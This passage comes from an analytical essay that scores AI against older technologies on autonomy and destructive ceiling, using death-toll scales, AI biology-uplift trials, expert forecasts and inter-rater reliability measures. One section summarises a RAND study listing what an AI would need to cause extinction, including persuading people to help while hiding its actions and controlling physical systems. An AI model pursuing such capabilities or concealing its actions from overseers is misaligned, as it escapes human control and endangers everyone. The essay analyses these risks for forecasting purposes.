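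On this view, a forecaster should leave autonomy out when measuring the distance between technologies, and instead predict what level of autonomy people will choose. Older technologies are more helpful for that prediction. Shneiderman observes that people can hand more control to machines as conditions become more standardised, such as in a lift shaft. He also rejects the idea that more automation must mean less human control, since the user of a highly automated camera still decides what to photograph.

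To find an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues suggest letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then giving it more help in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The help it needed determines its level. An agent that completes 60% of the tasks alone would be at level 5 if the required rate were 50%, but at a lower level if the required rate were 90%. The measure therefore partly reflects capability, which the proposal was meant to keep separate from autonomy. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a cheaper method, which scores the code that runs an agent without running the agent. Feng and colleagues reply that code alone doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

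People can limit an AI system's autonomy, but this is only weak evidence that they will. Anthropic's figures show that users remove approvals as they gain experience, and Feng and colleagues worry that those who keep approvals will agree to actions without reading them. They also point out that an agent that can earn money on its own after one click of approval may be about as risky as one that needs no click. Where speed matters, as with airbags, designers deliberately take the person out of the decision.

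### Autonomy as the end of the comparison

A more radical response is that autonomy takes AI out of the class of tools. The history of electricity or chemistry records what people did with a technology, and a forecaster can apply it to a new tool because people will again choose the actions. If AI chooses many of the actions itself, that history describes the wrong actor, even if AI closely matches the earlier technology on cost or generality. Autonomy contributes at most 4 of the 24 points in the distance formula, but on this view a high autonomy score should rule out the comparison altogether.

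Sienicki and Sienicki doubt that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, since automated planning, adaptive control, learning from feedback and software replication all have long histories. These precedents weaken the claim that AI is wholly new, but none of them is an example of a past technology that combined these abilities at today's level.

The strength of the objection depends on what is being forecast. The number of firms that buy coding agents will depend on prices, managers and staff training, as it did with earlier software, so the older cases remain useful. They are much less useful for predicting whether an agent will cause harm its operator didn't intend, because the main uncertainty is then which actions the agent will choose. For that question, a forecaster could look beyond technology. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the law on people who act for others, such as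 company directors and attorneys. These cases at least involve actors who choose their own actions, although a director can be sued or sent to prison and an AI agent cannot.

### Scores

| Technology | Autonomy | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | Its control systems keep to settings |
| Internet | 0 | Routers follow fixed rules, and worms are separate software |
| Nuclear technology | 0 | A chain reaction runs only through fuel that people have assembled |
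| Biotechnology | 1 | Engineered organisms can reproduce and spread |
| Cryptography | 0 | An algorithm carries out one fixed procedure |
| Industrial chemistry | 0 | Operators choose the product and the process |
| AI, low scoring | 1 | A chatbot answers one request at a time |
| AI, high scoring | 4 | An agent works through long tasks without approvals |

The rented agent's score of 3 in the earlier table of units is still right if the user approves important actions, but it rises to 4 if the user turns approvals off. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but its top level requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight or control. A 4 here requires only that an agent perform long tasks without approvals, and it reflects what some users allow, not typical use.

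The low score of 1 may go out of date first. Twelve of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues documented are chat applications with tools that let them act, and these no longer fit the description used to justify that score.

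## Scoring the destructive ceiling against nuclear and biological weapons

An agent that works without approvals can do only as much damage as its tools and surroundings allow. Many disputes about a technology's destructive ceiling, the most harm it could plausibly cause, come from the word "could", which has at least four meanings:

- **Record**: the harm the technology has caused so far.
- **Tests**: the harm that experiments show it could do.
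- **Model**: the harm in a credible calculation whose steps other people can check.
- **Not ruled out**: the harm that nobody has shown to be impossible.

Allen and Chan rate AI's destructive potential "High" without specifying which meaning they intend. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic work on what could end humanity, uses the weakest meaning when it concludes that extinction "cannot be ruled out". The review names climate change, nuclear weapons and AI among the new threats, so this meaning does little to distinguish between dangerous technologies.

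### Dupuy's lethality index

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, made an early attempt to score very different weapons on one scale. He directed the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army that runs from the Macedonian pike to the atomic bomb. His theoretical lethality index for a simple weapon is

rate of fire × targets per strike × effect × range factor × accuracy × reliability

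where effect is the chance that a hit puts someone out of action, and the range factor is 1 plus the square root of the range in thousands of yards. For a breech-loading rifle of the late 19th century, this gives 300 × 1 × 0.8 × 1.707 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 229.

| Weapon | Theoretical lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| First World War machine gun | About 12,700 |
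| French 75 mm gun | 340,000 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 48,550,000 |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | 661,500,000 |

Several of the inputs are guesses. Dupuy's team assumed that one sword blow in five disables an opponent, and that an explosion hits one soldier for every four square feet it covers. Soldiers don't fight that close together, so the index measures what a weapon could do to ideal targets.

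Real battles were much less deadly than the index implies. The machine gun's index is about 270 times the musket's, but the team estimated that its actual lethality per day in battle was only about 5.5 times the musket's. One reason is that soldiers spread out. An army of 100,000 occupied about 8 square miles in the Napoleonic Wars and 140 in the First World War. A ceiling based on how people behave today can also be too high, because people change their behaviour once they know the danger.

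According to the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy later used the index in his combat models. The index doesn't suit pathogens, which spread from one victim to the next and have no rate of fire, or AI, which has no blast radius. Deaths are a cruder measure, but they apply to nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI.

### A logarithmic scale of deaths

If the one-megaton bomb's bar on a chart were one kilometre tall, the sword's would be 0.03 millimetres. Dupuy's team therefore plotted the index on a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the value by the same amount. Deaths also need a logarithmic scale, because if 4 meant the whole world population and the levels were evenly spaced, a disaster that killed 10 million people would round to 0.

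The anchors below count deaths from one attack, accident, epidemic or war, with each level allowing for 100 times more than the one before:

- **0**: up to 100 deaths
- **1**: up to 10,000
- **2**: up to 1 million
- **3**: up to 100 million
- **4**: more than 100 million

For D deaths between 100 and 100 million, the score is (log₁₀ D − 2)/2, rounded up. An event that kills 200,000 people gives (5.3 − 2)/2, or 1.65, which rounds up to a score of 2.

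Two raters whose estimates differ a hundredfold, at 300,000 and 30 million deaths, are only one point apart on this scale, and that point counts no more in the distance formula than one point on generality. The advantage of such wide levels is that a rough estimate is often enough, since doubling it usually leaves the score unchanged. The top level has no upper limit, so a war that kills 200 million people gets the same score as human extinction. A forecaster who cares about that difference needs a separate question for it.

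### Nuclear weapons and pathogens

Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. The lower figure comes from American surveys in the 1940s and the higher one from a reassessment in the 1970s. Nuclear weapons score 2 for their record on either figure. Later tests showed that much larger bombs work. The biggest, set off by the Soviet Union in 1961, was over 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and a bomb of that size could kill millions in a large city.

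No two nuclear powers have fought a war with these weapons, so any higher score depends on models. Calculations from the 1980s put the deaths from an attack on the United States with about 100 one-megaton warheads at more than 10 million, even if the attacker aimed at industrial or military targets. Including the effects of fire multiplied the expected deaths by two to four, though this estimate was very uncertain.

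The largest modelled death tolls from nuclear war come from famine. In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled how soot from burning cities would affect sunlight, crops and fisheries. They found that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Critics doubt that so much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. A team at Los Alamos simulated a regional nuclear war in 2018 and found that far less would. The famine researchers replied that the simulated target had too little to burn. The death toll also depends on how governments would share food. But Xia and colleagues put direct deaths in the American-Russian war at about 360 million, so on their figures nuclear weapons would score 4 even without famine.

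Natural pandemics are the best evidence for how destructive pathogens can be. The 1918 influenza killed about 50 million of the world's roughly 1.8 billion people, though estimates range from 17 to 100 million. The same share of today's population would be about 230 million. Medicine has improved since then, and antibiotics would save many of those who died of bacterial pneumonia after catching influenza. But the Black Death was worse than the 1918 pandemic, killing a third or more of Europe's people in the 14th century. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, a toll that would score 3.

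Pathogens have a smaller record as weapons. In the Second World War, Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China, and estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. During the Cold War, the American armed forces released supposedly harmless bacteria near cities and found that the bacteria could reach most of the inhabitants.

| | Record | Tests | Model | Not ruled out |
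|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cultivated or engineered pathogens | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| AI | 0 | 1 | 1 or 4 | 4 |

AI scores 0 for its record because no known event with AI as its main cause has killed more than 100 people. Crashes of partly automated cars have killed people a few at a time. Armed forces have used AI to help choose targets, but it is hard to say which deaths would have happened anyway. AI scores 1 for tests because agents can break into computer systems, and an attack on hospitals or power supplies might kill hundreds or thousands.

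AI's score rises four points between its record and what nobody can rule out, while the scores for nuclear and biological weapons each rise two. A stricter rater could count only genetically altered pathogens, which have caused no confirmed deaths. The biological weapons score would then also start at 0 and rise as far as AI's. Disagreements about the ceiling for AI or for these pathogens are mostly about whether to use the record or what nobody can rule out.

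### AI as a multiplier

AI doesn't need a destructive ceiling of its own if it helps people make something that has one. On this view, an AI system that helped someone cause a pandemic would inherit biotechnology's 4. What AI changes is the chance that someone succeeds:

expected deaths per year = yearly chance of an epidemic × average deaths in an epidemic

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a model in which help from AI raises the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the 0.85-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That average would score 3, although the worst case could be much higher.

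Researchers have begun to measure *uplift*, the extra success people have at a task because they can use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone with harmless material on tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus.

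| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. With only nine people finishing the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people than the other group completing the step in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

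The participants' accounts are consistent with a modest benefit. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the group with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping. The models gave good instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when a task needed precise biological data.

Uplift appears much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, while accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. However, novices with and without AI scored similarly on one set of long-form virology questions. Comparing the two studies suggests that handling materials and equipment is still a barrier for novices, even when a model can answer their questions.

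### What forecasters make of the uplift evidence

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The question was about the risk in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

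Part of the condition may already hold. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Matching a top team is a harder test than beating most individuals, but o3's result is close enough to make the 1.5% relevant. Yet models from about the same time gave novices only modest help in Hong and colleagues' laboratory, so testing a model alone may be a poor guide to what its users can do.

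A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compared forecasts with the result of the laboratory trial. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term predictions, came closer to the result than experts in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the result, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

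The plausible range for Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate ends at 2.62, so the trial probably rules out a fivefold uplift for novices using those models. It doesn't rule one out for the models of late 2026, or for trained biologists, who might lack only one piece of knowledge. None of this evidence changes the destructive ceiling, because a smaller uplift makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't reduce the number of people a pandemic could kill.

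The problem with inheritance is that it could apply to almost anything. Biologists need electricity and use the internet, and 5 of the 76 people in the trial's internet-only group finished the core tasks without AI. AI Frontiers observes that having more physics PhDs makes it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and nobody regulates degrees as weapons. A rater who gives AI a 4 as a multiplier needs a reason not to give the internet a 4 too.

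The best reason for the multiplier is that AI might make expert guidance fitted to one person's mistakes widely available. Such guidance is still rare. Nearly everyone who might want to start an epidemic already has electricity and access to websites, so these no longer determine who is able to start one. The results so far support this argument only weakly, so the multiplier belongs in the high scoring alone.

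### AI as an independent cause

AI could also cause a catastrophe that no person intended. Vermeer led a 2025 RAND study of this possibility, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try.

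| Route | The team's judgement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not an extinction threat | People are too numerous and dispersed, even for all of the 12,000-plus warheads |
| Pandemic | Plausible | Isolated communities would survive |
| Climate change | Plausible only with gases far stronger than carbon dioxide | Secret production on an industrial scale |

Killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

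Vermeer concludes that to cause extinction, AI would have to acquire that goal, control the physical systems that pose the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running after society collapsed. He considers this combination very demanding but thinks someone could plausibly create such an AI, even by accident.

The study's standard of extinction is too high for a destructive ceiling, because a nuclear war that AI started would not meet it and would still score 4. But all three routes depend on dangers that exist without AI, so even here much of AI's ceiling comes from those dangers. Unlike in the multiplier case, the AI chooses the harm, so the evidence on autonomy is important. An agent that lacks Vermeer's four capabilities and can act only through computer networks has roughly the internet's ceiling of 1.

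### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best-known attempt to put probabilities on these outcomes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part between June and October. They forecast individually before discussing their forecasts in groups. The table shows the median probabilities by 2100, with experts answering for their own field. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

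| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |

Both groups considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The organisers asked about engineered pathogens only in a separate survey, because they worried that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas.

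Months of debate did little to reduce the disagreement about AI. Neither side had much incentive to be accurate about 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 and, in some cases, rewards for predicting other participants' answers. Experts who choose to study AI risk may also have been more worried about it to begin with.

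The results since then don't clearly favour either group. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI's progress, with superforecasters further off. They had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the experts' 8.6%, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial. These results suggest that superforecasters are too slow to expect new abilities and experts are too quick to expect those abilities to have practical effects, but two cases are too few to be confident of that.

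In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put similar questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It distinguished between catastrophes from any source and catastrophes that AI causes directly. Someone might exclude a pandemic that a person started with AI's help from the second category, and so give a low estimate there despite worrying a great deal about AI helping people cause harm.

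The tournament's superforecasters and experts disagreed about how likely AI is to kill hundreds of millions of people, but a ceiling score measures only how much harm is possible. A superforecaster who puts the chance at 2.1% and an expert who puts it at 12% both think it could happen, so both could give AI a 4.

### Is a conjectured ceiling comparable with a demonstrated one?

Many people will object to giving AI the same score as nuclear weapons, which have destroyed two cities. AI Frontiers similarly argues that the effect of nuclear weapons on world politics is plain, while it is still uncertain whether AI's help to unskilled weapon-makers is a real or hypothetical risk.

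A common reply is that nuclear weapons were also conjecture in 1939. Several studies in Hatz's review compare today's AI with nuclear research before the first bomb test. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research secret before anyone could be sure the danger was real. A rater who counted only demonstrated harm would have scored fission at 0 in 1939, and that score would have been badly wrong by 1945.

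The reply proves less than it seems to, because people remember the conjectures that came true. During the war, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. That would have been far worse than any bomb, and his colleagues' calculations showed that it wouldn't happen. (The fact that no technology has yet caused extinction doesn't settle the matter either.)

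The nuclear case is more useful for showing how a conjecture can gain a higher standing without a disaster. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry, which gave fission weapons a model five years before the first test. AI as a multiplier has part of such a model, since past pandemics show how deadly a pandemic can be and trials can measure uplift. For AI as an independent cause, researchers can look for the four capabilities on Vermeer's list, but they have no comparable calculation.

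The objection also overstates how much of the nuclear score anyone has demonstrated. Hiroshima and Nagasaki support a score of 2, and the 4 comes from models of a war that has never happened. A rater can therefore fairly compare modeled ceilings for AI and nuclear weapons, as long as they record that the nuclear models are much better. The physics of nuclear weapons is well established, and the main doubts are about how much soot a war would produce and how it would affect food supplies. For AI, it is also uncertain whether the mechanism works at all, so a range is more informative than a single score. Fission's score for 1939 was a range of 0 to 4 for the same reason.

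### Scores

The scores are based on the "model" column because the destructive ceiling refers to plausible harm. They include harm from using a technology but not harm from losing it, such as deaths in a blackout.

| Technology | Destructive ceiling | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | Shocks and electrical fires rarely kill many people at once |
| Internet | 1 | Attacks through it could disable hospitals or power supplies |
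| Nuclear technology | 4 | A large war could kill hundreds of millions |
| Biotechnology | 4 | An engineered pandemic could be as bad as the worst natural ones |
| Cryptography | 0 | It hides messages and does no physical damage |
| Industrial chemistry | 2 | Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War |
| AI, low scoring | 1 | Agents act through computer networks |
| AI, high scoring | 4 | It helps people cause a pandemic, or gains Vermeer's four capabilities |

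Chemistry's score is the easiest to dispute, because a rater who included explosives or the gas chambers of the Holocaust would give it a 3. The score of 3 given earlier to nuclear technology in 1945 is still valid as a ceiling, because the United States was about to produce several bombs a month and could soon have killed more than a million people.

The low score puts AI level with the internet on this attribute and 3 points below nuclear technology and biotechnology. The high score puts it level with nuclear technology and biotechnology, 3 points above the internet and 4 above electricity and cryptography. The low score needs review if a new laboratory trial finds a large uplift. The high score needs review if repeated trials with current models, including trials with trained biologists, find almost no uplift.

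## Measuring whether experts agree on the scores

AI's low and high scores differ by 3 points each on autonomy and destructive ceiling, and by 2 points each on diffusion speed and capital intensity. These ranges show which scores the evidence allows, but not whether other raters following the same rules would give the same scores. *Inter-rater reliability* is how much independent raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If it is low, AI's nearest neighbour depends partly on who did the scoring.

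### Allowing for lucky agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement. Suppose two raters judge 20 cells of a table as high or low, where each cell represents one technology on one attribute. They agree that 8 cells are high and 7 are low. Of the other 5, only the first rater scores 3 as high, and only the second scores 2 as high. They therefore agree on 15 of the 20 cells, or 75%.

That sounds good, but two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much better than chance the raters did:

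kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first rater chose high for 11 of the 20 cells and the second for 10. If they had scored at random at those rates, both would have chosen high with probability 0.55 × 0.50, and both low with probability 0.45 × 0.50.

chance agreement = 0.275 + 0.225 = 0.50

kappa = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The estimate is rough because it uses only 20 cells, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.88.

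Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every score is the same. In the autonomy column, biotechnology scores 1 and the other five older technologies score 0. A second rater who thinks only of insulin would give all six a 0. The two raters agree on five of the six technologies, or 83%, but the agreement expected by chance is also 83%, so kappa is 0. It is therefore best to report the percentage agreement alongside kappa.

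Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing scores, which makes it more practical for a panel. It calculates the expected disagreement from everyone's pooled scores. In the example, 21 of the 40 judgements are high and 19 are low, so two judgements drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 21 × 19 / (40 × 39), or 0.51. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, or 1 − 0.25/0.51, which is also 0.51. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. The example falls below both thresholds, so by that convention the two raters need a better codebook.

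### Why a gap of three points should count for more than a gap of one

Scores from 0 to 4 are ordinal, meaning that their order matters. Plain kappa ignores the order and treats 3 against 4 as just as bad as 0 against 4. Weighted kappa takes the size of each gap into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − average gap between the raters / average gap expected by chance

The table applies this to generality. Rater A gives the scores from the earlier table. Rater B uses the two alternative scores mentioned there, a 3 for biotechnology and a 1 for cryptography. Rater C, who is invented, swaps the scores for electricity and nuclear technology.

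| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Internet | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nuclear technology | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Biotechnology | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cryptography | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Industrial chemistry | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Percentage agreement with A | – | 67% | 67% |
| Kappa with A | – | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Weighted kappa with A | – | 0.75 | 0.18 |

B and C look almost equally close to A until we weight disagreements by size. Using the gap itself as the penalty suits the distance formula, which also adds up gaps. Many researchers square the gaps instead, which would give 0.88 for B and −0.23 for C. Alpha has an ordinal version that also gives larger disagreements more weight.

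High agreement across a whole table can also hide disagreement about AI, which matters most here. A table of seven technologies and six attributes has 42 cells, and only 6 of them are about AI. Raters who agreed on every score for the older technologies and on none for AI would still agree on 86% of the cells, so agreement on the AI scores needs to be reported separately.

### Experts place AI on the Technological Richter Scale

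No published study appears to have asked several raters to score AI and older technologies on these six attributes and then measured their agreement. The closest evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP has twice used the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer and forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. The scale ranks technologies by their impact on society and is roughly logarithmic, like the earthquake scale it is named after.

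The survey asked for the probability that AI would reach each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. The table gives the average answers from April and May 2026, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The top row is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

| Level | Examples in the survey | Experts | Superforecasters |
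|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7: technology of the month, year or decade | Windshield wipers, the VCR, credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel | 24% | 23% |
| 10: epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The panel had answered the same question in summer 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered it by more than one.

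Individual experts can disagree even when group averages are similar. In 2026, 53% of the matched experts considered level 8 the most likely, up from 38%. But two experts picked at random would choose the same level as most likely only between a third and a half of the time, depending on how the other 47% divided their choices.

The means also don't show how much of the expected impact comes from level 10. The experts give that level a probability of only 11%, but if each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below, as Silver intended, it accounts for about 80% of their expected impact. A small disagreement about the probability of level 10 can therefore change the expected impact more than a large disagreement about the probability of level 7.

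This scale rates a technology's forecast impact, not its attributes. Silver puts electricity at level 8 because it changed daily life, and nuclear weapons at level 9 largely because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. Two experts could therefore both put AI at level 9, one expecting it to resemble the printing press and the other expecting it to resemble nuclear weapons, and they might disagree on every attribute in the codebook.

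The LEAP survey also can't show whether experts agree about the past, since it gave them the older technologies as fixed examples and asked them only about AI. Calculating a reliability coefficient would require the same people to rate many technologies. Some of Silver's placements are open to dispute. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the blogger thezvi objects that Silver puts blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s but microwave ovens at 6. In his poll of readers, blockchain lost heavily to several level 6 inventions.

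### How much of the variation is disagreement

Forecasts can vary because people disagree with each other or because each of them is unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separate the two with a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's means

For example, suppose one expert expects AI to assist in 10% of work hours and another expects 20%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 5², or 25, and the variance between their means is also 25, so each accounts for half of the total variance.

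The real panel's split was almost the same. Across the questions in the first three surveys that let experts give a range, experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variation and disagreement between them 51%. These are overall figures, not figures for the Richter question. The split varies by topic, with disagreement making up 47% for self-driving taxis in 2030 and 59% for sales of AI-discovered drugs in the same year. It also depends on curves that Murphy and colleagues fitted to three points of each expert's forecast, so the extremes of each forecast are partly guesswork.

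If the same split held for attribute scores, agreement on a best guess would remove only half of the variation. A rater who gives AI's destructive ceiling a 3 but thinks 1 or 4 quite possible should be able to record that uncertainty. Otherwise, the panel will look more certain than its members are.

Choosing raters from different professions may not add much variety. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Most of the disagreement was within professions, so a panel should include people known to hold different views on AI.

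### Ratings of technologies since 1978

Psychologists have been rating technologies on shared scales for much longer. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two co-authors asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, including electric power, nuclear power, pesticides and vaccinations. Besides risk and benefit, the participants rated nine characteristics on seven-point scales, such as how new the risk is, how well science understands it and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

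Two factors explained most of the differences. *Dread risk* covers hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and *unknown risk* covers those that seem new, delayed and poorly understood. In follow-up work, experts and three groups of laypeople gave similar average ratings on the nine characteristics. This is encouraging for scoring by attributes, because people who disagree about a technology's overall risk may still describe it similarly.

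Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online and found that the rank order of risks had hardly changed in almost 40 years. The participants agreed with each other much less than this stability suggests. Their coefficient of concordance, which is 1 if everyone ranks the items identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated, was 0.50 for benefit and 0.37 for risk.

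Both findings can be true because averaging removes individual quirks. If the average correlation between two raters is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The concordance for risk implies an average correlation between raters (r) of roughly 0.37. At that value, the average of 5 raters has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of 40 has a reliability of 0.96. Another 40 people from the same population would produce almost the same averages, although any two of them might disagree badly.

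Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, found the same contrast with 382 participants and a list updated with nine contemporary items on concerns such as global warming and fake news. The two factors appeared clearly in averaged ratings but had only modest support in individual ones. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that researchers in this tradition have nearly always used the same misleading method, so repeated results don't prove the model valid. Attribute scores have the same problem, since a second panel can repeat the first panel's mistakes.

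Recent studies have extended this approach to AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how the public and academic AI experts see AI's risks, benefits and overall value. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on probability and severity. Neither study compares AI with older technologies. The psychometric scales also leave out most of the attributes used here. The scale from chronic to catastrophic is close to destructive ceiling, but none of the nine scales measures generality, diffusion speed or capital intensity.

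This work found that people tend to see technologies they consider useful as safer, and those they consider risky as less useful. A rater who admires AI may therefore give it a higher score for generality and a lower one for destructive ceiling, without any evidence that the two are linked.

### Facts, definitions and the future

A low alpha doesn't reveal why raters disagree, and the remedy depends on the reason.

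Some disagreements are about facts. One rater may think an enrichment plant costs $500 million and another $50 billion. A shared file of evidence can settle or at least narrow such disagreements, and the codebook can specify which sources to prefer when estimates conflict.

Other disagreements are about definitions, such as the one between Allen and Chan's low cost for AI and Vermeer's high threshold. LEAP had to drop a question on AI in school classrooms because forecasters read it in opposite ways. Answers to a well-worded question can also be misreported. The panel had predicted what share of its members would choose a "rapid progress" scenario in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The first version of the results presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that nobody had asked the panel for that probability, and the institute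 corrected the wording.

People often agree on examples more easily than on definitions. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), AI researchers classified six technologies as AI or not without being given a definition, and largely agreed on five. 93% counted the voice assistant Siri as AI, and none counted binoculars. But when two coders sorted the researchers' own definitions into types, they initially agreed on only 56% of them. That would give a kappa of 0.12 if the coders had used two types equally often, or 0.41 if they had used four. This contrast is a good reason to put examples next to each rule in a codebook.

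Raters cannot settle disagreements about the future by looking up the answer. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. Two raters could therefore agree on what AI will be able to do in 2035 and still give it different scores for diffusion speed.

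A better codebook reduces the first two kinds of disagreement but can only conceal this one. For example, if the codebook defined destructive ceiling as recorded harm, nearly everyone would give AI a 0. Alpha would rise, but the scores would no longer measure whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

A coordinator can find out whether raters are scoring different units, using different evidence or expecting different futures by changing one thing at a time. Suppose one rater gives AI a 1 for autonomy and another gives it a 4. The coordinator first asks both to score the same unit, such as a coding agent with approvals turned off. If they still differ, she gives them the same records of how that agent works. If they then still disagree about the score for 2035, they are disagreeing about the future, and the coordinator should record both views.

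### A procedure for a panel of raters

The panel needs a codebook that specifies the unit, the date and the operator for each technology, and gives an example of each score. The examples should come from technologies outside the comparison, such as railways or lasers, because a score the raters have already seen can't count as evidence of agreement.

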